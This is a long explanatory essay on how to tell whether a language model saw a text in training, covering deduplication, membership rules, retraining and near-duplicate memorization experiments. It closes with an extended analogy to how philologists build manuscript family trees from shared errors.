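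Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the "any shared n tokens" rule in their retraining experiment because it is broad. That breadth makes it a poor test of whether a model saw a particular text, especially when n is small. *Infini-gram* looked up new human-written text in a corpus of 360 billion tokens after removing overlapping documents. For at least half of the tokens, the preceding six tokens appeared in the corpus in the same order. Almost any English passage would therefore count as a member at n = 5. Even 13 tokens can be too few. Lee and colleagues note that OpenAI's 13-token check for GPT-3 flagged up to 90 percent of benchmark tasks as possibly present in the training data.

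Cooper and colleagues use a rule that tolerates a few edits, and its result also depends on the length tested. With one edit allowed, the forum posts are enough for the last 50 tokens to count as a member, but the full passage counts as a member only because of Article A. A report of membership needs to state the length, the tolerance, and the tokenizer.

### What deduplication removes and what it leaves

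Developers delete repeated text before training, so a web page may be missing from the corpus or may have lost a paragraph. They usually start by removing whole documents. *K2-V2* (2025) describes how the developers of an open model removed exact copies, grouped near-duplicates from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and other sources, and kept one document from each group. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), the "fuzzy" deduplication method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-3 was MinHash.

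Document-level deduplication can remove most of a corpus. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.7 to FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. The remaining documents still contained much repetition. Only 54 percent of the text they analyzed was in lines that occurred once, and only 43 percent was in sentences that occurred once. They treated lines that differed only in their numbers as identical, which raises the measured repetition somewhat. The most frequent repeats were mainly page templates, licenses and advertisements. Rarer repeats were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted text.

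In the invented case, nearly all 461 pages could pass a document-level filter with a similarity threshold of 0.7 and reach the training set. Even if the pages contained only their part of the passage, Article A would have a similarity of 0.58 to a Group B page and 0.47 to a forum post. Two forum posts with the same quotation fall below 0.7 once each has about a dozen tokens of its own.

Removing repeated substrings has a stronger effect. Lee and colleagues' program searches the suffix array for runs of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and keeps one copy of each. The first 60 tokens of the passage occur on 401 pages. If the program keeps Article A's copy, the article stays intact and Group B loses its text. If it keeps a Group B copy, the article shrinks to tokens 61 to 100. The corpus would then still contain every word of the passage, but no page would contain all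 of it, so a model could learn the passage only from fragments.

For very large corpora the outcome also depends on how developers divide the work. As Wang and colleagues explain, they usually split the corpus into shards and search each one separately, so copies in different shards go unnoticed. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues analyze, the program deletes every copy of a repeated run if two or more fall in the same shard. With C copies spread at random over N shards, the chance that a given copy survives is

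(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With 100 shards, each of the 401 openings has a 1.8 percent chance of surviving, so about seven would remain, and Article A would almost certainly lose its opening. Each of the sixty forum quotations has a 55 percent chance, so about 33 would remain. The corpus would most likely contain the second part of the article, a few copies of the opening and many copies of the altered quotation. An investigator who found Article A on the web and assumed that the model had trained on all of it would then be wrong.

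### What deduplication did to memorization

An early large study by Lee and colleagues examined C4, a web corpus whose creators had already removed some duplicates. It still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding ideas 61,036 times, and about 7 percent of its tokens were in repeated runs of at least 50 tokens. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on the original corpus and on deduplicated versions, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.93 percent of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original corpus were part of a 50-token run copied from the training data. The figure was 0.19 percent after removing near-duplicates and 0.14 percent after removing repeated substrings.

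Some copying remained after deduplication. When Lee and colleagues prompted the original model with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training example, it came close to the true continuation more than 40 percent of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still more often for duplicated examples than for unique ones. Lee and colleagues thought that stricter deduplication might be needed. Altered copies could have survived, or the duplicated text could have been easier to guess, since text that appears on many pages is often formulaic. Their experiment did not separate these causes.

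Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models with up to 1.5 billion parameters produced a sequence that occurred ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on C4 after duplicate substrings were removed emitted about 20 times less training text than one trained on the original. An investigator should therefore count the fragments as well as find the full copy. In the invented case, Group B repeats its text 400 times, while Article A occurs once.

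### How often copied spans occur

Researchers can now look up each copied span in the corpus of a much larger model. Barmina and colleagues gave three open models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from their own training data and sampled ten continuations for each. The models were Comma, trained on the openly licensed Common Pile, DFM Decoder, which continued Comma's training with Danish text from a corpus called Dynaword, and OLMo 3 32B, trained on Dolma 3. Between 9 and 14 percent of the continuations contained a copied span of at least 50 tokens. For each of these, they counted how often the first 50 tokens of the longest span occur in the corpus:

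| | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of occurrences | 25 | 5 | 71 |
| First 50 tokens occur once | 19% | 22% | 1% |
| First 50 tokens occur 100 times or more | 40% | 8% | 46% |
| Whole span occurs once | 44% | 50% | 5% |

The first and last percentages differ because a copied span can be longer than 50 tokens. For Comma, the whole span occurred once in 44 percent of cases, but its first 50 tokens occurred once in only 19 percent. In the other 25 percent of cases, the first 50 tokens occur in several places in the corpus, but the whole span occurs in only one. Article A and Group B are related in the same way. This is rare in Dolma 3 because copies are often neighboring near-duplicate documents.

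In the same experiment, most of the long matches came from documents other than the one that supplied the prompt. Only 1 to 2.2 percent of continuations matched the next 50 tokens of the prompt's own document. An investigator who compared the output only with that document would have missed most of the long matches.

### When the corpus is closed

Outsiders cannot search the training data of GPT-4 or most other commercial models, so researchers search public text as a stand-in. Barmina and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Michael Aerni and co-authors that compared the output of chat models with a 10-terabyte web snapshot. Up to 15 percent of the output overlapped with the snapshot in stretches of at least 50 characters. This figure may miss a good deal of copying because the snapshot is not the actual training data. Some matches will also be chance, since 50 characters is only about a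 dozen tokens. For Llama 2, *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) used the public corpus SlimPajama as a stand-in and states that the matches were not confirmed training examples.

A stand-in corpus can show that a text was publicly available, but it is a poor guide to how often a model saw that text. Nik Khah counted copies of 747 sentences from six novels in the OLMo 2 and Pythia corpora. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, where 1 would mean that both corpora put the sentences in the same order. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in one corpus and about ten times in the other.

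An ordinary web search also returns pages published after the model's training ended, including pages that quote the model's own output, and it misses pages that have since disappeared. A dated archive such as Common Crawl avoids these errors, but it covers only what its crawler collected and would not reveal the research corpus of Times articles that the publishers say OpenAI obtained. Even if an archive contains only quotations from an article, the developer may have had the whole text.

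### Why finding a source is not enough

Even a complete search of the right corpus shows only that a source was present in it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the model's answer. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found the model's line of arithmetic, ending in 210, word for word in the training data. A model that had learned to do this calculation from other problems would have written the same line.

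Copy counts are weak evidence too, at least for ordinary sentences. Nik Khah tested whether the model that had seen a sentence more often also predicted it better. For each of the 747 sentences, the test compared the difference in how well an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model predicted it with the difference in its copy counts in their training data, looking only within the same novel. The rank correlation was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would mean that more copies always went with better prediction. Copy counts explained less than 1 percent of the variation. They seemed to matter much more above about a thousand copies, but sentences that common are famous lines, so it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of fame.

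The invented case shows why counts cannot settle which page a model used. *Infini-gram* also describes a simple predictor that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus and counts which token follows it there. Suppose it has reached token 71 and can see the whole passage so far. Only Article A contains all that text, so the predictor gives A's word at token 72 a probability of 100 percent. If it could look back at most 27 tokens, it would find 61 matching pages, sixty of them with the forum's word, and A's word would get 1 in 61. With 28 tokens, it would favor A's word again. A neural network does not use a fixed cutoff of this kind, and the counts do not show how much weight it gives to text that far back.

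## What models can build from fragments

In the invented case, 461 pages contain some of the passage, but only Article A contains all of it. Could the model have produced the passage from the other 460 if Article A had never been in the corpus? Researchers have studied this kind of question by deleting texts from a corpus and retraining a model on the rest, and by training models on deliberately damaged copies of a text to see whether they can produce the original.

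### Deleting the copies and retraining

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly, which it did for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted these sequences from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and gave it the same prompts.

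The result depends on what "deleted" means. The program slid a 50-token window along the corpus and removed the window if it shared a run of n tokens with any of the collected sequences. At n = 50 this removes only perfect copies, so a copy with one changed word stays in. At n = 5, five matching tokens in a row are enough to remove a window.

| Shared run that triggers deletion | Corpus kept | Sequences the new model still completed |
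|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (perfect copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

After every exact copy was deleted, the new model still completed about 60,700 of the sequences word for word. Results were similar across model sizes. The smallest model, with about 300 million parameters, still completed 48 percent of the sequences, and the three larger ones, with up to 2.8 billion, completed 40 to 41 percent.

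The effect persisted with longer sequences. With 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation, the new model completed 43 percent of the sequences after exact deletion. The completion rate was still 14 percent after the program removed everything that shared any run of 50 tokens with the sequences, which meant they were not members even under the broad "any shared 50 tokens" rule.

Some of the drop to 1 percent in the 5-token row may come from a weaker model and not from the missing passages. The 5-token filter removed almost a third of the corpus, including many ordinary phrases, so the new model learned from less text and a different mix of it.

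Liu and colleagues also retrained the 1.6-billion-parameter model five times on the corpus without perfect copies. Each retrained model completed between 39.6 and 43.6 percent of the original 151,598 sequences, but which ones varied. Only 22.5 percent were completed by all five models, a little over half of those the first retrained model completed. One retrained model is therefore weak evidence of whether a single passage was memorized directly or reconstructed from fragments.

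### What the surviving sequences were

Most of the examples the paper prints for exact deletion are standard text from large websites. One is a genealogy site's invitation to join its community, in which only the surname changes. Others are a study-guide site's citation block, a stock definition of dyslexia, and the opening of a plant encyclopedia entry. The examples from the 100-token test also include the preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

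To find out where the model could have learned such text, Liu and colleagues picked two survivors at random for each of three filters and searched the corpus for sequences within 20 token edits of them. The search took a lot of computation, so they checked only these six sequences, and all six had near-duplicates. One was the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. In one of its near-duplicates, an ellipsis replaces the words "speedy and public", and in another, a comma is missing. The filters did not delete these versions because they are not exact copies.

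Stronger filters left a different kind of text. Some famous passages got through the 20-token filter, including the Constitution's clause on the supreme law of the land, presumably because copies differ in capitals and punctuation often enough to break every long run of matching tokens. At 10 tokens, many of the surviving passages come from a site of slide presentations whose pages print each title twice, so the title is already in the prompt and the model only has to repeat it. At 5 tokens, the surviving passages are mostly template completions: the alphabet, a times table, a list of state abbreviations and calendars that count through the days.

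Three rough checks support the same conclusion. As the filter got stricter, the standard GPT-2 XL, which was trained on other data, completed a growing share of the sequences that survived it. So did a model trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified more of them as simple patterns. Liu and colleagues found no surviving sequence that required more than assembling neighboring text or continuing a recognizable pattern.

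The 40 percent therefore mixes reconstruction from near-duplicates, copying from the prompt, and predictable text that a comparison with matched controls would have excluded. An investigator has to keep these explanations apart. Nearly all of the 1 percent left by the strictest filter is predictable text, so it gives little support to the idea that a model can assemble ordinary prose from five-word fragments.

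Another group has since repeated the experiment with a different model. *Train Once, Answer All* combined ten experiments in one training run to save the cost of ten separate runs, changing 1.8 percent of the data in total. The model, a version of OLMo-2-1B with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 210 billion tokens. It completed 74.4 percent of the sequences in the memorization experiment without having seen any of them verbatim, which confirms that the effect occurs in a modern open model. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier 40 percent, because the model was trained on six times as much text from a different corpus.

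### Training on damaged copies

The fragments left after filtering depend on what happened to be in the corpus. To control the fragments, Liu and colleagues chose three texts of about 250 tokens each that their models were very unlikely to have seen: part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google announcement of its Willow quantum chip. The researchers made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the damaged versions alone. They then prompted the models with the opening of the undamaged text.

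The experiments damaged the texts in three ways. Stitching kept one unbroken chunk of the text in each version and filled every other position with random tokens. Different versions kept different chunks, and neighboring chunks overlapped. Token dropout kept the whole text in order but replaced tokens at random positions with random ones. Case flipping switched the case of randomly chosen letters.

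Most models could not stitch the text together from chunks of 25 tokens, and only some could with chunks of 100. Making the chunks overlap more had little effect. Token dropout worked even when each token had a 50 percent chance of being replaced, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, still completed the text verbatim. At that rate, the chance that a given run of 50 original tokens stays intact in one version is 0.5⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion, so a search for 50-token runs would almost certainly find nothing.

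Dropout seems to work because the original is the only token that the model sees repeatedly at any given position. About half of the versions keep it, while the replacements in the others come from the whole vocabulary and almost never match one another. Liu and colleagues compare the process to a denoising autoencoder, a program that learns to recover clean data from noisy input.

Models also recovered text from case-flipped copies, which a person can still read. A tokenizer splits "This is a string, or is it?" into nine tokens and "this Is a sTRIng, or is It?" into thirteen, and the two have no sequence of three tokens in common. The models recovered the words but not always the capitals, and the paper ignores case when counting matches. Recovery was harder when dropout and case flipping were combined, and small models failed more often. In general, larger models needed less help.

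The stitching result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods differ in more than the size of the pieces. A version with a 25-token chunk is about 90 percent random tokens, so the model spends most of its training trying to predict noise. Liu and colleagues name this as a main problem with the method. Noise may not be the whole explanation. Many models failed on versions with a 100-token chunk, which are about 60 percent random, but almost none failed on versions with half the tokens dropped, which are about 50 percent random. In the dropped version, the model could still see the order of the whole text at once.

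All three methods also start from the complete text. Making 2,000 versions of an article with random gaps requires having the article, so the experiment better represents how a developer could hide a source than how text gets duplicated by accident on the web. Real quotations appear in coherent pages rather than among random tokens, which should make them easier to learn. It is still unknown whether a model can assemble an ordinary article from scattered quotations. Liu and colleagues write that they did not manage to force an output with naturally occurring data.

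### How much an altered copy counts

Near-duplicates evidently help a model memorize a text, an effect that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) call mosaic memory. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, they measure this effect with the exact-duplicate equivalent, ρ (rho). A near-duplicate with ρ = 0.6 adds 0.6 times as much to a model's memory of a text as one more exact copy would.

Shilov and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to write 200 canaries, invented texts planted in training data to measure what a model remembers. Each canary was 100 tokens long, and they tossed a coin to decide whether to include it in the training data. For each one they included, they made nine altered copies and scattered these and the original through a public-domain book. They then continued training a small open model, usually GPT-Neo 1.3B, on the collection of books.

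They then tested how well a membership inference attack could tell the planted canaries from the others. Such an attack scores each text by how probable it is under the model. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted canary gets a better score than a randomly chosen unplanted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For comparison, they repeated the training with one perfect copy of each planted canary, then two, and so on. This yields a curve that links the number of perfect copies to the AUC. The AUC for the altered copies falls somewhere on the curve, and the number of perfect copies at that point is the equivalent number, ν. Since one of the ten copies was always perfect, the formula leaves it out of both counts:

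ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

In one run, Shilov and colleagues replaced 10 of the 100 tokens in each altered copy. The resulting AUC matched that of 6.36 perfect copies, a figure they obtained by interpolating between six and seven. So ρ = 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. The mean over five runs was 0.65. For other amounts of damage the same model gave these means:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | ρ |
|---|---|
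| 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.08 |

Two copies with 10 tokens replaced in each contribute more to memorization than one exact copy. The values of ρ were similar across four model families, ranging from 0.60 to 0.65 with 10 percent of tokens replaced and from 0.13 to 0.19 with 50 percent replaced. Training settings such as the learning rate changed the AUC a great deal but barely changed ρ.

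ρ is limited in two ways as evidence of where a passage came from. First, the model always saw one perfect copy, so ρ measures what near-duplicates add to a full copy and cannot show that they replace it. Second, a good attack score is much easier to reach than word-for-word output. Even with ten perfect copies, GPT-Neo 1.3B reproduced the second half of only 4 canaries in 100, and GPT-Neo 2.7B only 5.

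Near-duplicates brought the outputs closer to the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the larger model's continuations averaged 0.11 after a single copy, 0.20 after one exact copy and nine with 10 percent of their tokens replaced, and 0.34 after ten exact copies.

### Gaps, noise and scattered pieces

Shilov and colleagues used the same measure to test which kinds of damage matter. They cut each canary into five pieces of 20 tokens and put random tokens between them. With one random token at each cut, ρ was 0.83; with ten, it was 0.70. It was still 0.21 with a random token after every original token.

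Then they scattered the pieces separately through the books, too far apart for the model to see two of them together, and ρ was 0.48. The model could have reached this score without joining any pieces, because each piece teaches it the 20 tokens inside, and an attack that scores the whole canary benefits from every piece the model recognizes. The 0.48 reflects what the model gained from memorizing the pieces separately, and the further increase to 0.83 came from seeing them in order.

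Memorized fragments can improve a model's score on a passage without enabling it to produce the whole passage. In a made-up example, a 100-token passage consists of five memorized pieces. The model gives each token a probability of 0.95, except at the four joins between pieces, where it gives the next token 0.01 because it has never seen that token in that position. The perplexity of the whole passage is about 1.26, close to the 1.05 it would have if the joins were as easy as the rest, because perplexity averages over all 100 tokens. But word-for-word output requires every token to be right, so the probability of producing the whole passage is about 1 in 14 billion, against 1 in 170 without the bad joins. Greedy decoding would leave the passage at the first join where some other token is more probable.

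Token order also matters. When Shilov and colleagues shuffled a canary so that 10 percent of its token pairs were in the wrong order, ρ fell to about 0.53. Shuffling blocks of ten tokens so that half of the pairs were reversed still gave 0.44, compared with 0.31 for ten-token pieces scattered through the books, so some of the benefit came from having the pieces together.

The position of the removed tokens also matters. Cutting them from the beginning or end of a canary lowered ρ the least, because it left one long run intact. Removing 20 tokens at evenly spaced positions, which left no run longer than four tokens, lowered ρ to 0.38. A model therefore memorizes more from an excerpt that stops early than from a full-length copy with errors throughout, if both have lost the same number of tokens.

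The two sets of experiments suggest that models are better at filling gaps in a text than at joining separate pieces of it. Models combine nearly complete copies well when the copies are damaged in different places, because at each position most copies still agree on the original token and the surrounding text supports it. Short pieces that never occur together combine poorly, at least in the models and amounts of training tested so far. The evidence is stronger for the first finding than for the second. The evidence comes from models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, and success in the damaged-copy tests rose with model size.

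In the invented case without Article A, the join is the easier part, because the prompt already contains the first six tokens of the forum quotation. Token 72 is harder because all sixty posts have the same wrong word there, and the model would most likely produce it. In the dropout test, by contrast, the original token beat many different alternatives that each appeared about once. If each post had misquoted a different word, 59 of the 60 would have the original at any damaged position, and a model that never saw Article A could well produce its text exactly.

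The measure ρ would not capture this difference. Shilov and colleagues found that it made little difference to ρ whether the replaced position was the same in every copy, so copies with one token in a hundred replaced have a ρ of about 0.91 either way. At that rate, sixty posts would count as about 54 perfect copies of the quotation. That may be right for 55 of its 56 tokens, but the posts contribute nothing at token 72.

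### Shared words matter more than shared meaning

Shilov and colleagues found little evidence that models remember a text's meaning in a way that lets paraphrases strengthen their memory of the original. When they replaced ten tokens with words that fit the context, ρ was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for ten random words. Replacing fifteen tokens with fitting words lowered ρ to 0.52, so changing five more tokens reduced it slightly more than using random words did.

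Full paraphrases did worse than random damage. They had three chat models rewrite each canary and used the rewrites as the altered copies:

| Writer of the paraphrases | Average number of four-token runs shared with the canary | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

ρ rises with the number of shared runs, as expected if the model learns the surviving wording and not the meaning. Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random words had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases, even though they are hard to read. Canaries that were nearly gibberish before any changes showed the same pattern. The researchers tested small models that were already trained, and they leave open whether a large model trained from scratch would remember more of the meaning.

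An exact passage is therefore more likely to come from reprints, quotations and copies with typing errors than from summaries or retellings of the article.

### Near-duplicates in a real corpus

All this matters mainly if near-duplicates are common. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the original data by almost half.

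They picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each occurred about 1,000 times in the corpus, leaving out trivial ones such as long rows of spaces. Then they scanned 5 percent of the corpus for sequences that differed from these by up to 50 token edits, and scaled the counts up. The scan took 96 hours on 80 processors. On average, each sequence had:

| Token edits allowed | Near-duplicates besides the 1,000 perfect copies |
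|---|---|
| up to 10 | about 3,000 |
| up to 14 | about 4,000 |
| up to 50 | more than 20,000 |

The closest of these near-duplicates probably add more to memorization than the exact copies do, since thousands of copies at a ρ of 0.6 or higher outweigh one thousand at 1. To check that real near-duplicates behave like artificial ones, the researchers planted some from SlimPajama in the same experiment. The ρ was 0.71 for copies with up to 10 edits and 0.32 for copies with 41 to 50. Their examples of near-duplicates include software licenses with different formatting, near-exact book excerpts, and Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow one template and change the name and a few facts.

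Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens, the usual stricter method, would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of each sequence and about 6,000 within 30.

These counts are for very common text, which Shilov and colleagues chose deliberately. They did not expect a randomly chosen sequence to have many near-duplicates. SlimPajama has over 700,000 sequences that occur at least 1,000 times, but they make up a small part of its 627 billion tokens. A paragraph from the middle of an ordinary news report may have no altered copies, in which case reconstruction is implausible.

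### Whether a near-duplicate counts as training on the text

Liu and colleagues conclude that the shared-run rule for membership fails for every choice of n, since a large n misses the altered Sixth Amendment and a small n flags common phrases. So a model's ability to complete a passage does not prove that the passage was a member of the training data. A dishonest developer could also train on damaged copies of a benchmark and truthfully report that the benchmark shares no long runs with the training data.

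Cooper and colleagues replied in 2026 that such findings do not make extraction unreliable as evidence of memorization. They consider near-duplicates "functionally members" because the model has seen the content, despite small changes. On this view, a corpus that keeps an altered copy of the Sixth Amendment still contains the amendment, and a model that completes it has memorized it. They therefore object that Liu and colleagues counted such texts as non-members. They add that a negative result for one procedure has no bearing on a calibrated claim made with another.

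The two groups hardly differ on the facts. Liu and colleagues describe many of their survivors as "de facto members" under some other definition, and attribute the rest to patterns that a model can guess. Both groups would agree that the new model learned the Sixth Amendment from altered copies in its corpus, but they disagree about whether to say that it "trained on" the amendment.

A rule based on shared runs of length n is precise and easy to apply. But at n = 50, it lets the developer say that a text was not in the training data even though thousands of slightly altered copies were. At n = 5, it catches most of those copies, but Liu and colleagues had to discard 31 percent of their corpus to enforce it.

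A rule that tolerates edits fits better with what people mean when they ask whether a model has seen a text, but the answer then depends on how many edits the rule allows. For one of their measurements of near-exact output, Cooper and colleagues allowed five edits in 50 tokens. Liu and colleagues searched for neighbors that could differ by almost 20. Under the stricter tolerance, some survivors would still count as absent from the training data, while under the looser one, the template pages for two different French communes would begin to count as copies of each other. Searching with a tolerance is also slow, as the four-day scan of one-twentieth of SlimPajama shows. No reasonable tolerance would find a passage that exists only in scattered pieces, because a 20-token piece of a 100-token passage is about 80 edits away from the whole.

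The wording also has practical effects. Suppose a court or a privacy law requires a developer to remove a text and retrain. Under the strict rule, the developer has complied once the exact copies are gone, although the model may still produce the text, as it did for 40 percent of the sequences in the retraining experiment. Researchers judge all other unlearning methods against retraining without the unwanted data, but Liu and colleagues warn that even this may not stop the output. Under the tolerant rule, the developer would have to find and delete every near-duplicate, including quotations on pages that other people wrote and had the right to publish.

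The broader word is less informative about a passage's origin, since a passage that passes the conformal test may come from Article A or only from the sixty misquotations. The stricter vocabulary distinguishes these cases, but "not explicitly trained on" can suggest that the passage had no source in the training data. As a possible solution, Liu and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar sequences as one unit of data. In the invented case, that unit might include both Article A and the forum posts, and it would be easy to determine whether the unit was in the training data. We still wouldn't know which of its pages the model relied on.

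## How philologists infer which manuscript was copied from which

Before printing, people copied books by hand, and scribes made mistakes. The author's own manuscript of an ancient or medieval work is usually lost, and the surviving copies disagree. To recover the original wording, an editor must work out which copies descend from which, because thirty manuscripts with the same reading count as only one piece of evidence if they all go back to a single copy. The same question arises on a small scale for the sixty forum posts in the invented case, which share a wrong word. Philologists, the scholars who study texts and their history, record the answer in a family tree called a stemma, a term that *Stemma* (2026) borrows for tracing the ancestry of language models.

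The method is often named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classicist who used it to reconstruct a lost early manuscript of the Roman poet Lucretius. Most (2019), summarizing research by the Italian scholar Sebastiano Timpanaro, writes that others had anticipated most of that edition and that Lachmann applied the method inconsistently. The method's central rule, that only shared errors prove manuscripts are related, took hold later. Paolo Trovato, in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), dates its first systematic use to an 1872 edition by the French scholar Gaston Paris. The German classicist Paul Maas set out the logic in a short treatise in 1927 and a paper in 1937. In 1934, Giorgio Pasquali published a long book on the many ways real manuscripts do not fit Maas's rules.

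### Why only errors prove kinship

If two manuscripts share a line that the poet really wrote, this shows only that the scribes copied it correctly, which they could have done in different countries from different exemplars (the manuscripts that scribes copy). But if both have the same nonsense in the same place, one scribe made the mistake and later copies inherited it, unless two scribes happened to make the same mistake. Philologists call this the method of common errors. The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains that "common" here means shared. An "error" is any departure from the original, including a deliberate improvement.

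Paolo Chiesa, in another chapter of Roelli's handbook, illustrates the rule with Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts from the ninth to twelfth centuries. At one point Augustus asks what he should say of so many illustrious murdered men. The manuscript in St. Gallen has the correct words "ac talibus", while the ones in London and Valenciennes have "actibus", which makes no sense there. These two must therefore share an ancestor that is not an ancestor of the St. Gallen manuscript. All three lack a large part of the story between chapters 7 and 8, so they descend from one lost copy that already had the gap.

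Philologists call a mistake an indicative error if it is so unlikely to arise twice that two copies sharing it must be related. Maas also required that a later scribe could not easily have spotted and corrected it. Such an error joins two copies that share it. If only one copy has it, the error separates them, because the copy with the correct reading cannot descend from the copy with the error. Trovato reports that later scholars noticed that these two uses depend on different properties. A joining error has to be unlikely to arise twice, while a separating error has to be hard to correct, and errors can meet either condition to varying degrees.

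### Four manuscripts and five mistakes

Suppose four manuscripts, K, L, M and N, tell the story of a bishop's journey, and an editor finds these mistakes:

| Correct text | Mistake | Manuscripts with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| a clause introducing the guide, Oda | no such clause, so Oda appears from nowhere | L, M, N |
| "they slept at Morlas" | "they slept at" | K |
| "four of the mules were blind" | "four of the mules were kind" | L |
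| "a pound of pepper" | "a pound of people" | M, N |
| a complete last sentence | the sentence breaks off after three words | N |

K cannot be the source of the others, because it has a gap where they have the name Morlas, and no scribe could have guessed the name. L, M and N all lack the clause about Oda. Three scribes are very unlikely to have dropped the same words independently, so L, M and N share an ancestor that also lacked the clause. K does not descend from that ancestor, because K has the clause and no scribe could have restored it by guessing.

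The shared ancestor is not L, because a scribe who read that four mules were kind would not have thought of "blind", which M and N both have. It is not M, because the scribe of L, reading "a pound of people", could not have known whether the author meant pepper, wax or wool. It is not N, because N lacks the end of the story, which L and M have. The ancestor must therefore be a lost manuscript, which we can call α, since editors label lost manuscripts with Greek letters. It already lacked Oda's clause but still had "blind", "pepper" and the complete ending.

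M and N share "people", which joins them against L. N also has every mistake that M has, plus one of its own. These are Maas's two conditions for treating one surviving manuscript as a copy of another, so N goes below M:

```
        original
        /      \
       K        α (lost)
               / \
              L   M
                  |
                  N
```

Each line in a manuscript family tree may stand for several lost copies in a row. Maas's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for N to be a copy of M. If the scribe of M made no new mistakes, N could have been copied from M's own exemplar and would look the same. Physical evidence sometimes settles the matter. Trovato repeats a case in which a speck of straw stuck to a page of a Euripides manuscript, and the scribe of another surviving manuscript took it for a punctuation mark and copied it. The straw came off in 1960 while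 a scholar and a librarian were examining the page.

The editor can now set N aside. Wherever N differs from M, N's scribe made a slip or a guess, so N has no value as evidence for the original unless M has since lost a page. The tree also determines how much weight each remaining manuscript gets. If L alone differs from K and M, the change happened in L. If K differs from L, M and N, those three count as only one source because they all go back to α. K and α carry equal weight, so the editor has to choose between their readings on other grounds. With a third independent branch, a two-to-one majority would have decided most such cases.

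Counting agreements alone would have been misleading, because K and L agree at two of the five places and so do L and N. But K and L agree only where both are correct, while at one of the places where L and N agree, both have lost Oda's clause.

### When two scribes make the same mistake

Some slips are so easy that scribes make them independently, which philologists call polygenesis. The classic example is eye-skip. A scribe copying "he fed the mules and watered the mules and slept" looks up after the first "the mules", looks back at the second, and writes "he fed the mules and slept". Two manuscripts that both omit the watering need not be related. If Oda's clause had ended with the same words as the clause before it, its absence from L, M and N would have been much weaker evidence.

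Scribes also drop a name from a list of similar names, or replace a rare word with a common one. In Seneca's satire, the London and Valenciennes manuscripts both have "nimium" (too much) where the author wrote "mimum" (a mime). Chiesa says that this would prove nothing by itself, because "nimium" is the obvious thing for a puzzled scribe to write. The neighboring word, "Fabam", belonged to a Roman idiom that medieval scribes did not know. All three manuscripts have "fama" or "famam" (fame) instead, and Chiesa takes this as proof of a common ancestor. By the standard he applies to "nimium", this is also weak evidence, much weaker than the gap between the chapters.

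Many weak errors together can be evidence that two manuscripts share a source. Suppose one scribe in ten would make a given slip, so that two unrelated scribes would both make it one time in a hundred. In a text with 500 places where such a slip is equally likely, they would share about five slips by chance. Five shared slips would therefore not suggest a common source, but forty would be hard to explain without one. Trovato recommends using a series of weak errors to confirm a tree that already rests on a few indicative errors.

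Those few can be hard to find. A doctoral study by Marchetti, which Trovato describes, compared five manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* with the surviving exemplars that professional scribes had copied them from. The scribes introduced a new significant error only about once every 800 lines. A short text such as a sonnet or a letter may contain no indicative errors, in which case the method cannot place its copies.

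### When a scribe uses two manuscripts

The family tree of manuscripts is based on the assumption that each scribe copied a single manuscript, but many scribes had two at hand and used one to correct the other. Philologists call this mixing contamination. In machine learning, the same word refers to benchmark answers appearing in training data.

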